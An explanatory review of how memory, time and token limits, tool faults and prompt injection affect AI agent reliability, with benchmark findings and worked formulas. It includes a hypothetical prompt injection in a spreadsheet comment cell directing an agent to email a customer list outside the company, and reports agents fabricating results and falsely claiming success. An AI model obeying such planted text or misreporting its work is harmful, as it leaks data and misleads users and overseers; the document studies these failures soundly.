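# How Operating Conditions Affect the Reliability of AI Agents: Resource Limits, Faulty Inputs and Prompt Injection

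## What reliability means for an AI agent and how it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. Businesses use agents to repair software, handle customer requests and update databases. Separate software, called the harness, runs the loop by carrying out the model's tool calls, returning the results and handling errors. The quality of an agent's work therefore depends on more than the model, and an agent that completes a task one day may fail at the same task the next, even if the model has not changed.

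A reliable system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated operating conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this definition, originally used for older machinery, to AI. It argues that anyone making a reliability claim must say what counts as a failure, which conditions the claim covers and what evidence supports it. An agent has many operating conditions, and one small job is enough to show most of them.

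### One run of the loop

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the total of the March sales table, a file of 2,000 rows. The harness sends the model the request and descriptions of two tools, one that reads files and one that runs short programs. The model responds with a call to the file reader. The harness executes the call and adds the file's contents to the text the model sees on its next turn. The model then writes a short program to add up the column of amounts, and the harness runs it and returns a number. The model puts the number in a sentence for the manager, and the harness ends the run because the response contains no further tool call.

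Operating conditions are everything outside the model's weights and the task that could have changed that number. A machine with too little memory will kill the program partway through. The harness stops tools that run too long. The model has a token budget, which caps how much text it may generate (a token is a word or a piece of one). When its reasoning reaches the cap, the output breaks off, perhaps before the total appears. The firm that serves the model may drop the connection, or run a compressed copy of the model to save money. The file reader may time out, deny access, or return the first 500 rows without indicating that 1,500 are missing. Somebody with access to the table may have typed an instruction into a comment cell to email the customer list to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, text planted in material the agent reads to make it act on the attacker's behalf.

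Resource starvation means an agent has too little memory, time or token budget. Faults are unintended breakdowns, such as a timeout, a refused permission or missing rows. Adversarial compromise is deliberate, as when someone plants an instruction in the agent's input, and the attacker can reword the instruction and try again. These problems need different remedies. Extra memory may help a program that has run short, but it won't stop an instruction planted in a comment cell. In their table of failure modes, Pan and colleagues list health monitoring and circuit breakers (switches that stop calls to a failing service) for timeouts and changed interfaces. For injected instructions, they list sandboxing, checks on where a text came from, and red teaming, in which defenders stage attacks themselves.

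### Loud and quiet failures

The same fault can have different results for the manager. When the file arrives with 1,500 rows missing, the agent may notice that the table stops on 8 March and report that it could not read the whole file. This is an honest failure, and the manager can get the file some other way. Or the agent may add up the 500 rows that arrived and present the sum as the March total, as confidently as it would have presented the correct one. The planted instruction can lead to another outcome, in which the total is correct but the customer list has been sent outside the company. A test that checks only the total would count that run as a pass.

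*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that people and programs downstream can recover from a visible failure, but not from an invented result that they take for real.

Agents notice explicit errors much more often than plausible but wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials, and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of 374. Even the lower figure slightly overstates how well agents detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly.

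Agents also sometimes report success falsely. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Among agent designs that explicitly declare a task complete, such false reports make up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a test suite of everyday tasks in personal apps, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026).

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for where failures of this sort begin. They collected 95 failed runs from systems of several agents working together, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full. Seventy-two of the runs ended in a wrong output and 23 in no answer. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These are one model's readings, and the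 study did not measure how far human readers would agree with them. The closest check compared where Claude and human labels placed the start of the error. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs that had such labels.

They also found, using a plain text search rather than annotators' judgment, that the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labeled the runs blamed some other agent in 21 of those 25, so a failure in serving the model was recorded as an agent's mistake.

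### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is whether an agent can do a task, and one success is enough to show it. Reliability is whether the agent succeeds every time, including when conditions are poor, such as when a file server is slow. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, concerns how much damage the agent's failures do. Most published scores measure capability or something close to it, namely the average share of tasks an agent completes, often from a single run.

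In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control handle reliability, and found the same four concerns under different names. They call these concerns consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and built twelve metrics to measure them in AI agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

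Consistency asks whether the agent behaves the same way when somebody repeats the task under identical conditions. Run one task several times and let p be the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1, and the expression simplifies to

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

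averaged over all the tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1. So does a task that it never solves, which is why the number means little without the accuracy beside it. A coin-flip task scores 0.

The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. For example, Agent A might solve the same eight of ten tasks on every run and never solve the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each of the ten, independently on every run.

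| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs | 80% | about 33% |

A manager can work with Agent A once she knows which two jobs not to give it, but she has to check all of Agent B's work because she can't predict which jobs it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably the other 10% may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when nobody does. Testing with few runs also inflates the scores of inconsistent agents. With only five runs per task, Agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would sometimes succeed on all five runs by luck.

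The remaining consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes across runs, the order in which it takes them, and what the runs cost.

Robustness is a ratio. For faults,

fault robustness = accuracy under faults ÷ accuracy without them

with a ceiling of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when tools start failing scores 0.9. The same ratio serves for reworded instructions and for harmless changes in data formats, such as a date in a different style. Since the ratio counts only correct answers, an agent that admits it could not read the sales table loses exactly as much as one that makes up a total.

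To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the success rate overall. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it got right than about those it got wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the manager can't use its confidence to decide which totals to check.

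For safety they use a formula that Pan and colleagues also adopt:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

The safety score is 1 minus this risk. A second language model reads each run, looks for breaches of set rules, such as changing a customer's booking without permission, and grades them low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a low-grade breach in one run out of ten has a risk of 0.025. An agent that commits a high-grade breach, such as wiping a database, in one run out of a hundred has a risk of 0.01 and so gets the better score. Because averages can hide such rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a hard constraint.

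### What the Princeton study found

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study uses only the 26 of its 50 tasks that remained after an earlier check for errors in the answer key. Each model attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the temperature was set to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. Further rounds used five paraphrases of each task, altered data formats, and faults injected into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

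Over those slightly more than two years, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability rose only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. Agents tended to pick the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors.

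Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to injected faults and changed data formats. Yet many lost accuracy, especially on GAIA, when another model had rewritten the request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle server failures better than rephrased requests.

The way the faults worked may partly explain the near-ceiling scores. In the published pseudocode, a call that draws a fault is automatically retried up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees the fault. If the experiments ran that way, only about 2.1% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reached the agent as faults, and about a fifth of ten-call runs would have included one. Also, 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, which are easy to detect.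 Incomplete data, the hard-to-notice fault in the sales example, made up 5%. The scores are therefore decent evidence that an agent with a sensible retry policy survives temporary outages, but very weak evidence about how it handles a file reader that returns 500 rows out of 2,000.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is distinct from capability in current agents, since two agents with equal accuracy can behave as differently as A and B. That seems right, and the arithmetic in the table is enough to show it. They grant that an agent that is always right would also be consistent, but say that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool ought to produce different ideas on different days.

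The researchers acknowledge several limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a different harness might give different results. They relied on a language model to judge safety breaches. Running at temperature zero may make agents look steadier than they would be in normal use. The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, and it leaves out uptime, which it treats as the server operator's responsibility. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent resists prompt injection, and little evidence that it copes when short of resources, although the memory and time available on a test machine can by themselves change a benchmark score. Pan and colleagues take a broader view and include expected adversarial conditions among those that a reliability claim must state. Their view is more sensible for an agent that reads strangers'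 emails and web pages, because such an agent routinely encounters hostile text.

### Success five times in a row

Researchers commonly score repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. Agent B has a pass@5 of nearly 100% and a pass^5 of about 33%, so the same agent can look excellent or poor depending on the measure.

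*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) shows how far pass@5 and pass^5 diverge in practice. The researchers, who work at Postman, a maker of tools for programming interfaces, ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks in simulated business software. The share of tasks a model completed at least once in five attempts (pass@5) ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, a spread of seven points. The share it completed on all five (pass^5) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of 44 points. The models differed much more in how consistently they completed tasks than in whether they could complete them at all.

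Real agents lie somewhere between A and B. The least consistent model in that test, GPT-5.4-mini, succeeded on 68.5% of attempts. If it had a 68.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded five times in a row on only 15% of them, but it did so on 42.2%. Much of its failure was therefore concentrated in particular tasks, where a user could in principle learn to expect it. Wan and colleagues argue that pass^5 is the figure to check before deploying an agent, because an agent that sends payments or changes records cannot retry without consequences.

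### How errors add up over a long task

The calculation for five runs in a row also applies to the steps within a single run. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and every step has to succeed, a 100-step run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability falls below one half at 69 steps. People often cite this calculation to explain why agents fail at long jobs.

This calculation assumes that every error is fatal, which is usually too pessimistic. In the sales example, the program might crash because the model misspelled a column name. The model can read the error message and correct the spelling on its next turn, so the mistake uses up one turn but doesn't end the task. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of fatal errors per step drops from 1% to 1% × (1 − r). Repairing half of them raises the 100-step success rate from 37% to about 61%, and repairing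 nine in ten raises it to about 90%. Over long tasks, the ability to recover can matter more than another fraction of a percent in accuracy per step.

The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently and are equally hard, and the evidence on this is mixed. Wan and colleagues built chains of up to 20 subtasks from pieces they had also tested singly. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single pieces, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on 20-piece chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact of grading, because a chain is not checked separately at every intermediate piece. They suggest the rest arises because a model that handles the early part of a simulated system tends to handle the later part too, so failures cluster rather than occurring independently. They do not attribute the gap to recovery.

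*Beyond pass@1* (2026), by contrast, reports a model that did worse on long tasks than its results on short ones predict. Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized open model, solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those. The paper's explanation is that agents persist in an error once they have made it. This can hardly be the full explanation, because the prediction already assumes that an agent never recovers from a failed stretch. The agent must also do worse on the stretches of a long task than on a short task, whether because the stretches are harder or because it is by then working from a cluttered history.

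Uneven difficulty alone can make the estimate badly wrong. If 99 steps never fail and one always does, the average success rate is 99% per step, but the chance of finishing is zero. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on long puzzles without tools, finds that errors are concentrated on a few hard steps. When a model is consistently wrong on one of them, even a majority vote over repeated attempts does not help. Failures were also concentrated in the APIFlow-Bench chains that Wan and colleagues analyzed. They excluded chains from two families that included tasks no model passed, which left 219 failing runs at the full length of 20. In 169 of these, the agent brought the simulated system into the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those 169 came from two of the nine simulated systems. Only seven of the 219 ended with the agent asking for clarification or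 reporting that it was stuck.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not an established law. It describes a pattern in the literature in which runs tend either to turn out fine or to go badly wrong, with no dependable way yet to predict which.

To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it and then remove it, and removing it may be harder. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 31% of them, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but none of the responses fully removed the error. This result can't be used as a recovery rate, because the runs came from collections of failures, and most runs in which the agent repaired its mistake would have succeeded and so been left out. When recovery failed, the agent typically made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled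 the old one. If the sales agent failed this way, it would remark that the total looks low, run its program again on the same 500 rows, and get the same number.

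## Limits on memory, processor and running time

An agent can correct its own mistake on a later turn, but not if the machine shuts down its run first. Operators still cap each agent's resources because they run many agents on shared hardware. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a coding agent's memory use can peak at 2 to 4 GB, so a server with 128 GB can hold only 32 to 64 agents if it reserves peak memory for each one.

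### How a container enforces its limits

Agents that run code usually work inside a container, an isolated group of processes with its own files on a machine that also hosts other containers. Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers across many machines, lets users set a request and a limit for each resource. The request is the amount Kubernetes reserves for the container, and the limit is the most the container may use. The container can exceed its request, up to the limit, when the machine has spare capacity.

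Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that processor and memory limits work differently. When a container reaches its processor limit, the operating system makes its processes wait, so the work slows down but continues. When a container tries to use more memory than its limit, the operating system typically kills one of its processes. Killing the main process stops the container, but if the killed process is a program the agent started, such as a test suite, the agent may see an error and try something else. The operating system kills processes only when it detects memory pressure, so a container may exceed its memory limit for a while and survive.

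Setting the request and the limit to the same number leaves no margin for brief increases in memory use. Suppose the sales agent has 1 GB for both. Its program needs 300 MB most of the time, but 1.1 GB for one second while it loads the table. Exceeding the limit for that second can end the run, even if the machine has 50 GB idle. With a request of 1 GB and a limit of 3 GB, the same run would finish.

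Memory spikes like this are common. Zheng and colleagues recorded memory use every second during 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, on software repair tasks, with no limits set. The harness used about 185 MB throughout. Tool calls, especially test suites, raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, about 15 times its average of 264 MB. A limit set at that peak would leave over 90% of the memory unused on average, while a limit near the average would kill the run during a spike.

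Past runs are a poor guide to setting resource limits. Peak memory varied twentyfold between tasks and barely correlated with the number of turns the agent took. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time.

Killing a process also does more harm to an agent than to an ordinary web server, which can simply restart. The agent loses its working history, and a second attempt may take a different route. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time in these runs. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a controller that slows down memory-heavy processes instead of letting the operating system kill them. They tested it by replaying three recorded memory traces that together needed about 1,233 MB on a machine with 1,100 MB available. Without the controller, the operating system killed one of the three processes;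 with it, all three finished. The test used no live agent, so it supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how many tasks the controller would save.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measures how these kills affect an agent's success rate. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench specifies memory and processors for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used those figures as both request and limit, whereas the service behind the leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

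Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Anthropic gives figures for three of the settings:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
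| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The main effect of raising resources to as much as three times the specification was to prevent crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points (p < 0.001), but the success rate did not rise significantly (p = 0.40). Anthropic's explanation is that most of the runs that crashed would not have reached a correct solution anyway.

Above three times, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4. Avoiding those errors can explain at most 1.6 points of the gain. The other 2.4 points or so, about 60%, must come from runs that would have failed under tighter limits for reasons other than an infrastructure error. Anthropic attributes this part of the gain to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

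This subtraction is only as reliable as the two differences it uses, and Anthropic reports a significance test for the full 6 points (p < 0.01) but not for this step. The 2.4 points may also include some kills, because a run might have counted as an ordinary failure if the operating system killed a program but left the container running.

A memory limit can rule out an approach that would otherwise work. In a task called bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on one another). Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Either approach can solve the task with enough memory,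 so a model's score depends partly on whether the approach it tries first stays within the container's limit.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects. It varied only the memory and ran 227 problems 10 times each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline, but Anthropic reported no significance test for this difference. A smaller effect makes sense because SWE-bench tasks use fewer resources.

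The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies. The Terminal-Bench settings also scaled the whole resource specification, so we can't tell how much of the 6 points came from memory and how much from the processor. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks publish a resource request and a separate limit for each task, and that readers distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the configurations match.

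Researchers at Amazon Web Services also found that agents scored higher without resource limits. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 closed models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with the memory and time limits and five times without. They describe the gain as roughly 5 to 10 points, but their tables show gains from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2, with an average of 5.6. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the smaller gains could be chance. The two weakest models gained least, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 73.9% to 83.1%. Extra memory and time probably do little for an agent that isn't capable of solving the task. Because the researchers removed both limits together, the gains reflect the extra time as well as the extra memory.

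### Running time and latency

A harness that enforces a time limit stops the agent at the deadline, even if the task is unfinished. The limit usually covers much more than the agent's own work. Gupta and colleagues found in their logs that slow responses from the model's servers and repeated calls used up time meant for solving the task. Running several tasks on one machine also split its network bandwidth, which slowed the software downloads that nearly every task needs. A processor limit can have a similar effect because it slows the agent's programs.

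Anthropic has observed anecdotally that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. The company has not measured the effect.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of how time limits affect agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, more than half of failed trials ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code, though the harnesses ran different models.

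Buchanan and colleagues then extended the deadlines to as much as 32 times the original. At the standard deadline, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's plain one. The longer deadline closed that gap and reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower, though at the standard deadline it appeared to make them much less capable. At the longest deadline, few timeouts remained except among small models, and more time alone would not have solved the remaining tasks.

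The effect of a time limit depends on how long the task normally takes. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial work, nine in ten runs of a company research task finished within about three minutes, and scores fell steeply under a 60-second limit. Nine in ten runs of a task writing business briefs finished within 106 seconds, and a 300-second limit caused no meaningful loss.

The same deadline also affects some models more than others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 took longer to complete successful runs than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that the gap was wider on harder tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a time limit stopped 12.6% of a 31-billion-parameter model's runs and 0.3% of a smaller model's. The larger model ran with simulated network delays and the smaller one on a workstation, so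 size alone may not explain the difference.

The effect of a time limit also depends on how unfinished runs are scored. *JevSpawn* (2026) describes an agent playing the number puzzle 2048 for up to 108 rounds. The agent scored 1,102 with no deadline. With a 300-second deadline it scored 125, and 85% of games ran out of time. Those games scored zero, however good the agent's position was. Terminal-Bench instead tests whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded passed. Some of those agents may have finished the task and still been checking their work when the harness stopped them.

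When an agent's environment keeps changing, a slow answer can be wrong by the time it arrives. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) tested models on live games that kept running while the models responded, and found that GPT-6.1-sol's median response time was between 5 and 31 seconds, depending on the type of game. More reasoning can therefore make results worse. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a result from Gaia2, an agent benchmark with a simulated clock, where higher reasoning effort led to lower scores on time-sensitive tasks.

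### Defective tasks as a rival explanation

A run under a tight limit may fail because the task is broken rather than because of the limit. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 for broken tasks. AI agents gathered bug reports and records of past runs, other agents diagnosed each task and proposed repairs, and a program reran the reference solution to see whether it still passed. The benchmark's maintainers made the final decisions.

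They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one kind. In 16 tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. In one of these, agents had to speed up a database query, and the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't include this requirement. In 12 tasks, something external, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight tasks had problems with their environment, mainly too little memory, time or processor capacity.

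The repairs were released as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, with Claude Code running Opus 4.6 gaining the most, according to the release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed. *Benchmarks as Software*, presented by Buchanan, Linderman and Re at the ICML machine learning conference, reports that on the changed tasks, 28.8% of the tokens used in failed trials on version 2.0 were wasted on work that counts as solvable in version 2.1.

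Defective tests can therefore lower an agent's score as much as tight resources can, and the results for individual tasks suggest that they lowered scores more here. In four tasks, the repair changed only the memory, time limit, processors or installed software. The pass rate across all agents rose by an average of 5 percentage points on these tasks, and the largest rise was from 75.0% to 86.7%. In eight other tasks, the repair changed only the tests or instructions, and the pass rate rose by an average of about 27 points. Most of that increase came from three tasks, including one that rose from 5% to 80%, while the pass rate fell slightly on three others.

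This comparison is rough. The audit aimed to give the reference solution only about one and a half times the resources it needed, which is far from removing the cap. Two of the five tasks with the largest gains also received both kinds of repair, so their improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

The audit also affects how to interpret the two resource experiments. Gupta and colleagues trace most of their gain to a handful of tasks that kept timing out, and all five that they name are among the 28 defective ones. Both tasks that Anthropic singles out as improving with more memory are also among the 28, although bn-fit-modify is not. Removing the limits did raise scores, but the size of the gain depends partly on how poorly the benchmark's limits matched what each task needed. An operator with different tasks shouldn't expect to gain the same 6 points.

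Sometimes limiting the number of processor cores an agent can see prevents a failure. Buchanan and colleagues recount that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had earlier repaired the environments of all 89 tasks and reported that this alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One repair reduced the number of cores visible to a task that builds a large program. With more cores visible, the build had started more jobs at once and run out of memory.

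Terminal-Bench has since changed its limits. For version 4.0, its team followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with ample time, memory and processor capacity and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the team says frontier models rarely or never reach. The team reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and says the remaining errors are mostly model refusals and answers that exceed the output token cap. It also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8 in the same release, so the improvement can't be credited to the new limits alone.

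Some resource failures are the agent's own fault and should count towards its score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, excludes runs interrupted by outages but scores those in which the agent used up the memory. This seems sensible, because an agent that loads a 40 GB file into a 4 GB container has made a mistake that its users would want the score to reflect.

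### Crashes and narrower strategies

Most of the losses measured here occur because a run stops before the work is done or because the agent chose an approach that does not work within the container's limits. A crash is usually easy to notice, since it leaves an error or no result. A timeout can be messier, because the agent may have changed only half the records it meant to change.

These experiments recorded whether the tests passed and whether the run crashed or timed out, but not what the agent told its user. They therefore don't show whether an agent short of memory or time admits it or presents a wrong answer as correct. *Late but Valuable* cites a finding that reasoning models under time pressure can stop early and answer incorrectly, so silent failures are possible, but their frequency is unknown.

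Claude's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 6 percentage points lower when memory and processor use were held strictly to the specification than when they were uncapped. Raising the cap to three times the specification cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not reliably improve the success rate.

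## Limits on the tokens a model may use to reason

An agent with plenty of memory and time may still use up its token budget before it reaches an answer. Each token takes another pass through the model, so the budget limits how long the user waits and how much the response costs.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They generate the reasoning and the answer as one stream of text, separated by a marker, and the token budget normally covers both. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a model that reasons for 1,800 has 200 left for its answer, and a model still reasoning at token 2,000 has none.

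*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, had 8,192 tokens to count the whole-number solutions of an equation. It reached the correct total, 117, only after rechecking the same steps many times, and it ran out of tokens while writing the answer, so its output ended with "answer is 11". The grading program found no valid answer, but a less careful program might have accepted 11. A version that the researchers had trained to reason more briefly solved the problem in 1,897 tokens.

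### How many chains have to finish

In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it reasons under a tight token limit. They ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, with reasoning on and off. With a budget of 512 tokens, the model solved 56.9% of the problems when it reasoned first and 93.1% when it answered directly. The direct answers also used fewer tokens, 152 on average against 460. With a budget of 256 tokens, it solved 18.0% with reasoning and 87.5% without.

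Let F(b) be the share of reasoning chains that finish within a budget of b tokens. Every chain either finishes or runs into the limit, so overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy(b) = F(b) × accuracy of finished chains + (1 − F(b)) × accuracy of cut chains

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the chains finished, and 99.0% of those gave the right answer. Of the 62.6% that the limit cut off, 31.8% still counted as right:

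0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The formula matches the measured score because it is true by arithmetic and all the numbers come from the same runs, so the match is not evidence for a theory. The formula is useful for predicting accuracy from a small trial. When Nie and colleagues estimated its terms from samples of 50 problems, their predictions across token budgets were typically off by about 3.5 percentage points.

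Chains that were cut off before finishing were still marked correct 31.8% of the time, mostly because the grading program took the last number in the unfinished reasoning when it found no marked answer. This raised the model's score, but about two-thirds of the cut chains still gave a wrong number or none. When software guesses an answer for a response that broke off, it can hide a failure that users would otherwise see.

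To find the point at which reasoning pays, set the formula equal to the accuracy of direct answers and solve for F:

F = (direct accuracy − accuracy of cut chains) ÷ (accuracy of finished chains − accuracy of cut chains)

F = (93.1 − 31.8) ÷ (99.0 − 31.8) ≈ 0.91

Reasoning would match the accuracy of direct answers only if about 91% of chains finished, and at 512 tokens only 37.4% did. The requirement is probably stricter for an agent, because a harness can rarely recover a missing tool call from half-finished reasoning. The accuracy of unfinished chains is then close to zero, which raises the required share to about 94% (93.1 ÷ 99.0).

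These figures treat the accuracies as fixed, but accuracy changes with the budget. The chains that finish within 512 tokens are mostly for easy problems. A larger budget also lets chains for harder problems finish, which will tend to lower the accuracy of finished chains and so raise the share that must finish for reasoning to match direct answers. In the experiment, reasoning caught up with direct answers at a budget of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens per problem and direct answers used 153.

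Reasoning also has little room to improve results on GSM8K, because the model already solves most of the problems without it. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, direct answers scored 68.4% and reasoning scored 54.8% with a budget of 2,048 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, reasoning scored 71.0% and direct answers scored 68.6%. On five tasks outside mathematics, the budget needed for reasoning to overtake direct answers ranged from about 512 tokens for simple true-or-false logic to more than 2,048 for judgments about causes.

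### Whether larger models lose more

Nie and colleagues report that reasoning lowered accuracy more in larger models at the same token budget. With 512 tokens and reasoning on, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.5% on GSM8K and a 27-billion-parameter one scored 18.4%. Both scored above 93% when they answered directly, so reasoning lowered their scores by about 77 points, roughly twice the drop for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger models wrote longer chains. Only 0.7% of the 27-billion-parameter model's chains finished within 512 tokens, so nearly all of its score came from guessed answers for chains that were cut off.

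Chain length explains the loss well, but model size probably does not explain chain length. The 8-billion-parameter model belongs to the Qwen3 generation and the other two to the newer Qwen3.5, so it differs from them in training as well as size. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter models lost almost the same amount, although the latter is three times as large. Nie and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on 120 problems, and it lost 38.3 points, close to the 36.2 that Qwen3-8B lost.

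Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, found the opposite relationship within Qwen3. They gave models 32,000 tokens for programming tasks and counted how often the reasoning used up the whole budget. The 8-billion-parameter model ran out most often, followed by the 14-billion and 32-billion models. Model size is therefore a poor guide to setting a budget, and anyone setting one should measure how many tokens the model's reasoning uses on the tasks it will perform.

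### When part of a chain is worse than none

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested four stronger models on mathematics problems, capping each model at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the tokens it used without a limit. With the 50% cap, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when it reasoned and 53% when it had to answer without any reasoning. With the 30% cap, the scores were 7% and 47%.

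The effect of limiting reasoning tokens varied widely between models. With a tenth of its usual reasoning tokens, Grok 4.1 still solved 83% of the problems. At the same fraction, GPT-5.1 solved none and Gemini 3 Flash solved 17%, compared with 67% without reasoning. The effect also depended on the format of the reasoning. With 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini solved 43% of the problems when it reasoned in program code and none when it reasoned in written comments.

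These gaps are rough estimates. The scores are all consistent with a set of 30 problems, which would make DeepSeek's 17% and 53% equal to 5 and 16 correct answers. Each cap was also a percentage of the model's own usual length, so a model that normally repeats itself had more tokens to spare, which may partly explain Grok's resilience.

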